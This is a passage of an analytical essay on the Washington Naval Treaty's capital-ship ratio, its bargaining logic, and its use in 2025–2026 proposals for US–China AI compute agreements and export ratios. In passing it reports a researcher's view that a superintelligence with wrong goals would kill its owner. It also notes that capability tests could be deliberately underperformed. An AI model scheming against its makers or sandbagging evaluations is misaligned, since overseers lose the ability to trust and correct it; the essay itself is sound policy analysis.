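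## Later judgements on whether the unequal ratio worked

Ernest May explains in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that opinions of the 5:5:3 ratio have changed with each new argument about arms control. In the 1920s commentators admired Hughes's boldness and criticized later negotiators for lacking it. When the powers resumed building warships in the 1930s, more commentators agreed with the admirals that the treaty was wishful thinking.

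In their 1940 history, *Toward a New Order of Sea Power*, Harold and Margaret Sprout credited the conference with preventing an arms race but also blamed it for false hopes that the democracies were slow to give up. After the Second World War, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, sceptics cited the naval treaties as evidence that any such agreement would need strict enforcement.

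Interest in the treaty revived around 1970, as the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear missiles. The political scientist Hedley Bull warned that limits on intercontinental missiles could push rivalry into other weapons, just as limits on battleships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Histories of the conference by Thomas Buckley (1970) and Roger Dingman (1976) emphasised domestic politics, and Dingman concluded that the Americans had shaped their offer "primarily for domestic political reasons".

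Political scientists used this work to warn against signing treaties without lasting public support and against assuming that public opinion would restrain a closed government as it does a democratic one. May cites Robert Kaufman's 1990 book on the naval treaties as an example.

The centenary brought more disagreement. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, was mostly sceptical. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, called the treaty a hopeful example but gave much of the credit to the other powers' fear of American shipyards. Robert Farley, in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, wrote that the treaties certainly saved money, though some blame them for helping Japan become a naval challenger.

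These writers disagree mainly about whether the treaty prevented a naval arms race, whether it left Britain and the United States weak in the 1930s, and whether the insult of the ratio helped bring Japan's militarists to power. Answering any of these questions requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty.

### The battleship race without a treaty

In his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, John Maurer estimates that if the conference had failed, the Americans might have finished the battleships Colorado, Washington and West Virginia within 18 months. After one more year of work, seven other American capital ships would have been more than half complete. Japan planned to finish the battleships Tosa and Kaga in 1922. The quarrel over the Mutsu had shown how hard it was to scrap a ship that was nearly ready, so each month of building made an agreement harder. The Admiralty expected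 the United States to have 24 modern capital ships by 1928, Japan its full eight-eight fleet of 16, and Britain 13 ships designed since Jutland.

Costlow doubts that the treaty changed much, because he thinks arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget as if there would be no great war for ten years. Kato Tomosaburo said there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to scrap it "when given a chance". Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992), using the Washington Conference to argue that arms control works only when nobody needs it.

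A government may want to stop building and still be afraid to stop alone. Hughes's offer to halt the American programme gave Kato his chance to stop. Buckley concludes that if the United States had dropped its ships without a treaty, Britain and Japan could have built as they wished. The agreed build-up that Maurer expected seems a more likely alternative. It would have resembled the American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s, which let both sides deploy new missiles. Shortage of money would have kept the fleets well below the Admiralty's forecast, but the most advanced ships would probably have entered service. The treaty therefore almost completely halted a race that would otherwise only have slowed.

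Maurer also points out that this halt was unusual. The governments at Washington kept many of their older battleships and gave up most of the newest, whereas arms control theorists expect governments to trade away old weapons and protect new ones.

Bull was right that rivalry moved to other ships, but it moved on a smaller scale. By April 1930 the three largest navies had finished or begun 37 cruisers with 8-inch guns, totalling at most about 370,000 tons on paper. That was little more than a third of the roughly 980,000 tons of new capital ships they had given up, and they would have built some of the cruisers anyway.

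Carriers are better evidence for Bull's argument. The treaty let navies convert unwanted hulls into carriers, and two of these, Japan's Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Buckley notes that American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s. He agrees with William Braisted's suggestion that the money saved on battleships went into the Lexington, the Saratoga and naval aviation. The treaty may therefore have saved the United States less than its admirers thought, while giving it a more modern navy.

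### British and American weakness in the 1930s

Goldstein and Maurer write in the introduction to their edited volume that the treaties kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. The limits themselves explain little of the slow American rearmament, because the United States built below its allowance for years. No treaty limited the number of cruisers before 1930, yet Congress paid for very few. Reaching the limits that the London Treaty then set would have cost the United States over a billion dollars, nearly three years of its entire naval budget.

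Buckley thinks the United States could have afforded to spend another $100 million a year on its navy, and points out that Americans had spent about $3 billion a year on alcohol before prohibition. Three presidents and their Congresses preferred to cut taxes and pay off debt. Since Congress would not pay for the ships the treaties allowed, it is unlikely to have paid for a larger fleet without the treaties.

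Costlow argues more convincingly that the treaties created an expectation of further treaties, so Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish. The events of 1927 to 1929 support him, because American politicians were readier to build when arms control had just failed than when they hoped it would succeed. After the Geneva conference failed, President Coolidge asked for fifteen heavy cruisers, provided he could suspend them if another conference met. Congress authorised them in 1929, which Buckley attributes largely to anger over Geneva.

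When Japan walked out of the London conference in January 1936, the Washington Post found "no cause for excitement", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Los Angeles Times cheerfully welcomed a naval race. The historian Stephen Pelz later judged that the conference's failure began the race that ended at Pearl Harbor. But President Franklin Roosevelt did not join the race at first. Maurer and Maurer write that he held back American building to try to bring Japan back to negotiations. In his own chapter, Maurer criticises Roosevelt for not starting a major building programme in 1937, when the tonnage limits had already expired. He thinks the British and Americans should have treated the end of the treaties as a warning.

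The limits did more harm to Britain, which had wanted to build. The naval holiday left British shipyards with no battleship orders except the Nelson and the Rodney. Admiral Beatty had warned in 1921 that idle yards could not rearm the country quickly. Buckley says that no historian has worked out what it cost the United States to close yards, lose skilled workers and later train new ones, and the same calculation would matter even more for Britain.

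Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He thought Britain should have built more ships and renewed its alliance with Japan. That would have meant paying for a fleet the government could barely afford and antagonising the United States, Britain's creditor. The plan also depended on Japan remaining a reliable ally after it seized Manchuria. Barnett is right that Britain lost building capacity, but he offers no safer way to keep it.

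Without the treaty, Japan would have been building too. Buckley gives an estimate of 10:11:9 for American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage in 1928 if all three navies had completed their programmes. The American fleet would then have been 11 per cent larger than Japan's, whereas the treaty made it 67 per cent larger. An unlimited race might therefore have left Britain and the United States weaker relative to Japan, at least until Japan ran out of money. Critics can fairly blame the treaties for encouraging delay and running down the shipyards, but it is much harder to show that Britain and the United States would have been stronger in 1936 without them.

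### The ratio and Japan's militarists

Costlow argues that a series of seemingly unequal agreements angered Japanese hardliners and led to political murders, including that of a prime minister. He dates the murder to 1936, but Prime Minister Inukai was killed in 1932. Maurer gives more weight to events outside the naval treaties. In his account, the rise of Chinese nationalism frightened the Japanese military, and fighting in China and the Depression then radicalised Japanese politics. May adds that the international settlements of the 1920s all depended on the American economy and collapsed when it failed.

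The case against the ratio is strongest for the Japanese navy, where resentment of it helped Kato Kanji gain followers and contributed to the supreme-command dispute of 1930. But the army, whose size no treaty limited, seized Manchuria for its own reasons.

A more generous ratio might not have helped. The London Treaty gave Japan almost 70 per cent in smaller ships, and the crisis that followed in Tokyo was worse than the one in 1922. Full equality would have answered the complaint about rank, but American naval planners would have opposed it because they wanted twice Japan's strength.

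Without a treaty, Japan's admirals would have kept their ships and more of their officers. They would still have fought the finance ministry over the budget, and the American immigration law of 1924 would still have offended the Japanese public. The ratio therefore probably helped one faction take over the navy and weakened civilian governments just as the army was escaping their control. The evidence does not show that Japan would have stayed peaceful if Hughes had offered it a higher ratio.

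Japan's case also complicates the warning about treaties between democracies and closed governments. Its governments of 1922 and 1930 answered to a parliament and overruled their own naval experts to sign the treaties. The officers who dominated policy after 1932 had opposed both treaties, so the democracies had to rely on a different kind of government from the one that had signed.

### The ratio as a bargain

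A theory of war helps to explain why Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 per cent and his successors refused it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight when both sides would save money and lives by agreeing on the result beforehand. In his example, two states are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

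A naval race is similar, because both sides pay for it and end up with a balance of strength they could have agreed on at the start. Let s be the share of the two fleets' combined strength that the weaker power, or laggard, expects to have if both race, and let r be its share under a treaty. Let c be the laggard's cost of racing and d the leader's, both measured on the same scale as the shares.

If they race, the laggard ends up with s − c and the leader with 1 − s − d. Under a treaty they have r and 1 − r. The laggard gains from the treaty if r is at least s − c. The leader gains if 1 − r is at least 1 − s − d, which means that r can be no more than s + d. Both gain only if:

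s − c ≤ r ≤ s + d

A ratio of 10:6 gives Japan 6/16, or 0.375, of the combined American and Japanese strength, and 10:7 gives it 7/17, or 0.412. Suppose that a race would have ended at 10:5, so that s is one third, and that racing would have cost each side 0.05, an invented figure. Both sides would then accept any Japanese share from 0.283 to 0.383, which includes 10:6 but not 10:7. This fits the position Hughes took.

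However, the fit depends heavily on s, and forecasts of how a race would have ended varied widely. The table keeps both costs at 0.05 and changes only the forecast.

| Forecast of a race | Japan's share, s | Acceptable treaties | 10:6 (0.375) | 10:7 (0.412) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed result of 10:5 | 0.333 | 0.283–0.383 | Both gain | United States would rather race |
| All ships begun or ordered by November 1921, by tonnage | 0.345 | 0.295–0.395 | Both gain | United States would rather race |
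| Admiralty forecast for 1928, by number of ships | 0.400 | 0.350–0.450 | Both gain | Both gain |
| Buckley's estimate for 1928, by tonnage | 0.474 | 0.424–0.524 | Japan would rather race | Japan would rather race |

By Buckley's estimate, Japan should have refused even 70 per cent. Kato accepted 60 either because he did not believe Japan could finish its ships or because he thought the cost would be ruinous. If the cost of racing to Japan is set at 0.10 instead of 0.05, the lower end of the range in the last row falls to 0.374, and 10:6 becomes just acceptable to Japan. However, 10:7 is then also acceptable to both sides. The model therefore cannot show whether Hughes refused 70 per cent because a race would have been better for the United States or because he thought he could get 60.

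Fearon would expect this kind of uncertainty. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. Sometimes this bluffing prevents an agreement that both sides would have preferred.

### How the bargain breaks down

The laggard will leave a treaty if it comes to expect a better result from racing. With a racing cost of 0.05, Japan would prefer a race to 10:6 once it expected more than 0.425 of the combined strength, or about 74 per cent of the American fleet. Maurer and Maurer describe how this expectation grew in the 1930s, as Japanese naval leaders argued that American wealth would matter little if politicians lacked the will to use it. Each year that Congress left the navy below its treaty allowance made their argument more convincing. The stronger side can therefore weaken a treaty by building less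 than it is allowed, even though this looks like restraint.

Japan's leaders were nearly right for a few years and badly wrong after that. In December 1941 Japan had 70 per cent of American tonnage, a share of 0.412. Subtracting the invented penalty of 0.05 leaves 0.362, slightly less than the 0.39 that the treaties had allowed Japan across all types of ship. Its planners expected to have only 30 per cent by 1944, a share of 0.231. The United States would then have had no reason to offer 10:6, because it could have done much better by racing.

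A bargain can also fail because racing becomes cheaper. The range of acceptable treaties is c + d wide, so it shrinks as the costs fall. If s is one third and each side's cost drops from 0.05 to 0.02, the range narrows to between 0.313 and 0.353. A 10:5 treaty would still work, but the Americans would rather race than grant 10:6. These costs depend on how heavily the people in charge weigh them. After Takahashi's murder, Japan's economy was no better able to support a large fleet, but his successors were much more willing to pay for one.

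The laggard may also value equal standing for its own sake. Let e be the loss it feels from signing any unequal treaty, however safe the treaty makes it. It then accepts only if r − e is at least s − c, so its minimum rises to s − c + e. With s at one third and costs of 0.05, Japan would reject 10:6 if e were greater than about 0.092. If e were greater than 0.10, Japan's minimum would exceed the American maximum of 0.383, and no unequal ratio would satisfy both. An equal ratio would remove this loss, but it would give Japan 0.5, far above the American maximum.

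This is close to what happened in 1934, when Japan demanded a common upper limit. In the model, the British idea of separate building programmes would have reduced e without changing r. That was not enough for the Japanese navy, which also wanted more ships.

### Shifting power and the decision for war

Fearon also explains how a change in relative strength can lead to war even when both sides understand each other perfectly. A rising power may want to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can enforce that promise. The declining power may therefore attack while it still has a chance, even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

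Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Japan and the United States are dividing a prize worth 1 each year, and that each values the prize a tenth less for every year it is delayed. The prizes for all years together are then worth 10 today. The United States has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on, and a war would reduce Japan's payoff by 1.

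If Japan fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the United States can offer it a peace worth only 1 from then on, or 0.9 in today's terms. Even if the United States gave Japan the whole prize this year, waiting would be worth only 1.9, so Japan would rather fight now.

In Fearon's general form, let p₁ be the rising power's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later, δ the value today of 1 received next year, and C the declining power's cost of war. The declining power attacks if:

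δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. Powell (2006) extended this work and found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down in several kinds of dispute.

A Japanese government document of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, follows almost the same reasoning. It predicted that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would finally be "forced to surrender to the United States and Great Britain without a fight". Costlow blames the Washington treaty for first opening this window of opportunity. But the treaty's limits had expired almost five years earlier, and most of the expected shift came from the ships that Congress ordered in 1940. The American oil embargo of 1941 also made delay more damaging to Japan. The treaty contributed by encouraging the Americans to start building late,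 which made the shift in strength so sudden.

In 1921 Hughes had handled a similar problem better. The United States was then the rising naval power and offered to destroy the ships that would have given it the lead. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, since this removes the other side's reason to attack. Scrapping a ship is more convincing than a promise because a replacement takes years to build. But the Americans kept their steelworks and their money, so they could only postpone the shift in power.

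### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Governments also need to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the same puzzle as Fearon, since an arms race, like a war, wastes resources that both sides could save by agreeing. They argue that a government often refuses to let in enough inspectors to remove the fear of cheating because the inspectors would also see its weaknesses. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns.

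Their model shows when a treaty can work without inspections. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the benefit of the agreement, which a cheat would lose on discovery, and G the advantage of having the new weapons. If one ignores the cost of the weapons, cheating does not pay when:

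[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so λ is low and τ is high. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as S is at least 0.11 times G. A government can convert civilian aircraft to bombers much faster, and other countries may not notice. If λ is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, S must be at least 0.83 times G, about seven and a half times the minimum for battleships.

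The interwar records that Coe and Vaynman cite fit this pattern. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspectors were unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns, and that other navies would easily detect a large excess of tonnage. It was too confident about tonnage, as the overweight cruisers showed, but right about the number of battleships. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production.

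France insisted on inspections for any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain resisted because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Its naval minister worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth. The Americans similarly worried that inspectors might show Japan how weak the Philippines' defences were. Inspections would therefore have been more dangerous for the fortification clause than for the limits on battleships.

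Such problems sometimes have a technical solution. American and Soviet negotiators at first failed to agree on inspections for intermediate-range missiles because both sides had secrets at the sites. In their 1987 treaty, they narrowed the inspections and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A War on the Rocks article has since applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI.

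Their theory explains why the powers limited battleships but not bombers. It is less helpful with cruisers, which were as easy to count in 1927, when the Geneva conference failed to agree on limits, as in 1930, when the London conference succeeded. In 1934 Japan could see that the Americans had built fewer ships than they were allowed, but it still wanted a different ratio, so it did not leave the treaty system because of an inability to detect cheating.

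## The naval treaty in proposals for AI agreements

People writing about AI have cited the Washington Naval Treaty mostly since 2025, and few are interested in its ratio. Those who want an international agreement use the treaty as evidence that rival governments once limited an expensive technology. Their opponents point to Japan's withdrawal. No published treaty proposal appears to divide computing power, chips or AI model capability between the United States and China in a fixed proportion. The closest equivalents are American plans for controlling chip exports, over which China has no say.

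### A draft agreement against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal to cite the treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. It proposes a halt that could last for decades, to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system, built with present methods, would cause human extinction.

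Their draft treaty limits training, the process by which a developer gives an AI model its abilities. It measures each training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
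| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts below the amount of training compute that developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty because it also set limits below existing levels, which forced the powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They add in a footnote that the treaty lists those ships by name. The same footnote appears in *Article IV*, a version of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence.

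The comparison is loose because the draft would require destroying very little. Developers have already released many of the older models to the public, so nobody could recall them, and companies could keep running the rest. The draft's limit on further training of older models is closer to the naval treaty's restrictions on rebuilding old battleships.

To prevent secret training, the draft would require each country to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and put it in a declared facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unregistered cluster of that size, running at half its theoretical speed, would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

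Each government would also submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty again here, because it included inventories of capital ships and required governments to notify one another of replacements. The draft goes much further than the treaty did, with inspectors in the data centres and monitoring at the chip factories.

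Counting operations would not be enough, because better methods have cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 9 × 10²⁴. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called the difficulty of checking this ban one of the plan's weak points.

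In the same talk, Scher cited treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the agreement to protect the ozone layer to show that regulating AI is less outlandish than it sounds. He warned his audience not to conclude that it would be easy. The draft also uses its precedents as evidence that governments can adopt such rules, not that the rules will work. The naval treaty is one of many examples, and the argument does not depend on it.

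### One limit for everyone

The draft gives the United States and China equal standing, above that of every other party. They would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto, and amendments they agreed on would bind all the other parties.

The draft sets the same training limits for all countries, just as Japan demanded a common upper limit for navies in 1934. But Japan wanted equal total tonnage, and the draft limits only the size of each training run, not how many chips a country may own or how many permitted runs it may carry out. If the United States had ten times China's computing power, it could complete ten runs of the largest permitted size in the time China needed for one. It could also serve about ten times as many users with existing models.

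The Washington Treaty set the same maximum battleship size for all five powers and used the ratio to limit their total tonnages. The draft is closer to the 1936 treaty that followed Japan's walk-out, which limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage.

An equal limit still requires the leader to give up more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", just as a low common limit on tonnage would have required Britain and the United States to make most of the cuts. They accept this because they think the race would end badly for the winner too. Scher said in his talk that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner as well.

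If both governments believed this, they would have little reason to argue over shares of a weapon neither wanted. A ratio is more useful to governments that want the weapon but would settle for less of it. In 1922 all three navies still wanted battleships.

Countries could still have to negotiate shares under this draft. One clause lets the executive council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the agreement. The clause allows for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but it includes no rule for dividing the supply between countries. The negotiators would have to choose among existing strength, need and equality, as Hughes and Kato did.

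An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium on training above a single worldwide limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a more lopsided bargain. In one of its scenarios, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American AI development slows down.

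The two countries then make a deal in which China mostly monitors the United States, because most of the chips are there. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. These benefits resemble the freeze on Pacific bases, which helped Kato accept a ratio he could not improve. Unlike the 1922 treaty, the scenario's deal places nearly all the restrictions on the stronger side, which accepts them to avoid a possible nuclear war.

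### Ratios in American export policy

American officials and analysts use ratios when they discuss how many chips to sell to China. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to limit China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's. His letter, summarised in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), would have the United States allow chip exports only while its advantage in computing power was at least 10 to 1.

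Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, suggest a slightly looser target of 8 or 9 to 1, a little below the roughly 10 to 1 advantage they thought the United States had. They contrast a fixed advantage with the policy of the Biden administration, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

The Trump administration has adopted a different ratio. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell some advanced chips to China. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the shipments of that chip for use in the United States.

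This 2-to-1 rule limits sales of particular products but does not limit each country's total computing power. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of computing power and China with 10. If American customers buy 40 more units of an approved chip and Chinese customers buy the permitted 20, the totals become 140 and 30, and the American advantage falls from 10-to-1 to less than 5-to-1. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise warned that sales within the cap would still greatly improve China's capabilities.

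Under the naval treaty, Japan accepted a lower ceiling in exchange for one on the American fleet, but none of these policies offers China a ceiling on American computing power. If that power doubled under Moolenaar's rule, China's permitted tenth would double too, but so would the gap between them, and the race would continue. The United States can stop selling chips to China, but it cannot hold China at 10 per cent without China's agreement, because China could make more of its own.

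### Japan's exit as a warning

*AI Dialogue with China*, written by the free-market think tank R Street the week before a 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, welcomes talks but uses the naval treaty to argue against letting them turn into binding limits. It describes two ways for a treaty to fail. A country can cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, or it can leave openly and build what it likes, as Japan did. R Street argues that the naval treaty favoured the country most willing to abandon it, because by the time Japan left, the other naval powers had spent years planning their fleets around its limits.

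Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the treaty's limits applied to all five powers until the end of 1936, then ended for all of them. Japan began the Yamato in November 1937, about a week after the United States began its first new battleship. These dates do not support the claim that Japan built freely while the others remained bound.

R Street's claim about the size of ships is better supported. Britain, the United States and France kept a limit of 35,000 tons in 1936 and raised it only in 1938. By then Japan had started building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons each. Its naval staff had asked for such ships before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

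R Street also blames the treaty for a naval weakness that the United States largely caused itself. Congress had long funded fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and when it changed its mind in 1940, it ordered more than enough to overtake Japan.

The stronger part of the objection concerns timing, which makes R Street's warning more serious for AI than it was for battleships. American shipyards needed several years to outbuild Japan, and Japan attacked before most of the new ships were ready. The United States recovered because the war lasted long enough for its industry to outproduce Japan's. A country that left an AI agreement might need only months to train a much better model. If that model sped up the country's research, the others might never catch up.

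A notice period helps only if it is long compared with the time needed to build the weapon. Two years was reasonable for battleships, which took about three to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, although the quickest schedule for a very large new one is twelve months. Finke is mainly worried about a country outside the agreement catching up, and wants the members to have time to respond.

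Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give twelve months' notice and to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the others could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Japan, by contrast, left the naval treaty with its fleet and shipyards intact. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China agreeing in advance to disarm before leaving, unless it was already convinced that superintelligence would be fatal to everyone.

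Finke would leave the right to withdraw out of an AI agreement if no outside country could build advanced AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the naval treaty. The example is a strange one, because the naval treaty let its members withdraw and Japan did. Finke also places Japan's notice of withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than thirteen years after the signing. The treaty is better evidence for another of Finke's points, that governments can agree on numerical limits for technology that nobody has developed yet.

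Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to any bargain with China. They expect China to cheat, while American law would force the United States to comply. They also think China is behind in the best models and in chips, so a general slowdown would help it. Their wider case against arms control between rivals relies on Colin Gray's *House of Cards*, which uses the Washington Conference as an example.

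The naval record gives limited support to their fear of cheating, since several navies built overweight ships but none of the three largest built a secret battleship. Their second argument is stronger, because a halt did help the weaker side in 1922. The treaty allowed Japan more tonnage relative to the United States than it would have had if both countries had finished their ships. Hughes could offer generous terms because Congress might never have paid for the American ships. Private companies pay for much of the American lead in AI, so a halt in AI would require the United States to give up something it is much more likely to get than those ships.

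### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments have started to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on either country's computing power. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose building on this with a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Neither promise would change the two countries' relative computing power.

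After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scher and colleagues include similar channels among the early steps towards a treaty, while R Street had recommended this kind of contact as an alternative to a treaty. But R Street objected to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side of the proposed talks, because it thought his department should not set technical norms for AI safety.

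Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

Neither government appears to have offered to freeze the American lead. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and it has tried to keep its advantage through export rules it can change whenever it likes. Dodge and Hochberg quote a more conciliatory line from the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which expresses the hope for peace "on terms favorable to Americans but that China can also accept and live under", but they consider that hope baseless. The phrase would fairly describe what Hughes offered Japan, though in the strategy it refers to relations with China in general.

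China's public position is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states this principle and opposes using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules and slow down the leader in AI. It could also reflect a sincere objection to American export controls, and a country that is behind has good reason both to seek those advantages and to oppose the controls.

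China could sign a common limit on training without contradicting its claim to an equal right to develop AI, because that right does not require equal numbers of chips. A treaty that assigned China a permanently smaller share would be much harder to defend. War on the Rocks concluded in 2023 that China's leaders were not interested in serious arms limitation because they believed they could achieve security by building up their arms.

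China has already faced the question of unequal limits with nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States wanted it to join arms talks with Russia. By the usual estimates, China then had about 320 warheads and the United States 5,800. Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the Americans came down to its level, but that he knew they would not. In effect, he was asking for a common upper limit. A government with that view is unlikely to accept a limit fixed at a tenth of America's computing power unless, like Kato Tomosaburo in 1921, it expects to do worse without a treaty.

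## How a fixed ratio of computing power would work

A treaty that fixed the ratio of computing power between the United States and China would need the same parts as the naval treaty. The two governments would have to choose a unit of measurement, count what each side already had, decide which chips belonged to whom and set ceilings. They would also need rules for replacing old chips and for withdrawing from the treaty.

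### Choosing a unit

R Street doubts that a suitable unit exists, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Its example is parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Counting them is a poor guide to what a model can do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

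But negotiators could count other things. The table compares four candidates.

| Unit | What it would limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held, weighted by speed | Total capacity | Chips are physical objects from a few factories | Ignores memory, software and skill |
| Chips added each year | Growth | Inspectors could watch the factories | Leaves existing stocks alone |
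| Operations per training run | The largest new model | Aims at the most powerful systems | Leaves nothing behind to count |
| Measured capability | The result itself | Closest to what governments care about | Developers could do badly on purpose |

A count of chips weighted by computing power is the closest equivalent to tonnage. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same arithmetic in the same time. The weighting is essential because if a treaty limited only the number of chips, both sides would buy better ones. *AI chips*, a page from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Broadcom's shipments of one type of chip rose by about 65 per cent in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power shipped doubled.

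H100-equivalents still leave out a lot, including memory and the links between chips. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has much more memory, which helps when running large models. Epoch AI's newer index includes both factors. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, considered limits based on memory and bandwidth but thought them too complicated to use except as secondary checks.

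China could also object that its chips are less useful than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented. Negotiators would have to agree on a discount or ignore the difference, as the naval powers did with old and new battleships in 1922.

A limit on yearly additions would not require scrapping anything, and if computing power grew fast, the limit would soon determine the total. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10. If they then add 100 and 20 units, the ratio falls from 7.2:1 to 5.7:1 in one year.

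Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to limit the operations used in each training run, because they want to stop dangerous models from being built and training compute is a reasonable proxy for ability. A per-run limit is less useful for a ratio. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, so a 5:1 rule based on it would allow China runs of up to about 10²⁶ operations. But the rule would not limit how many such runs either country carried out or how many copies of the finished model it used.

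Capability scores cannot easily be turned into a ratio, because a score of 80 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 40. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead use tests to adjust the hardware limit, lowering it when a model reached a given standard with less compute.

R Street is right that no unit measures AI capability well, but a treaty could still count chips. R Street also argues that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. This is a strong objection to limits on research, but a ratio of chips would not limit research.

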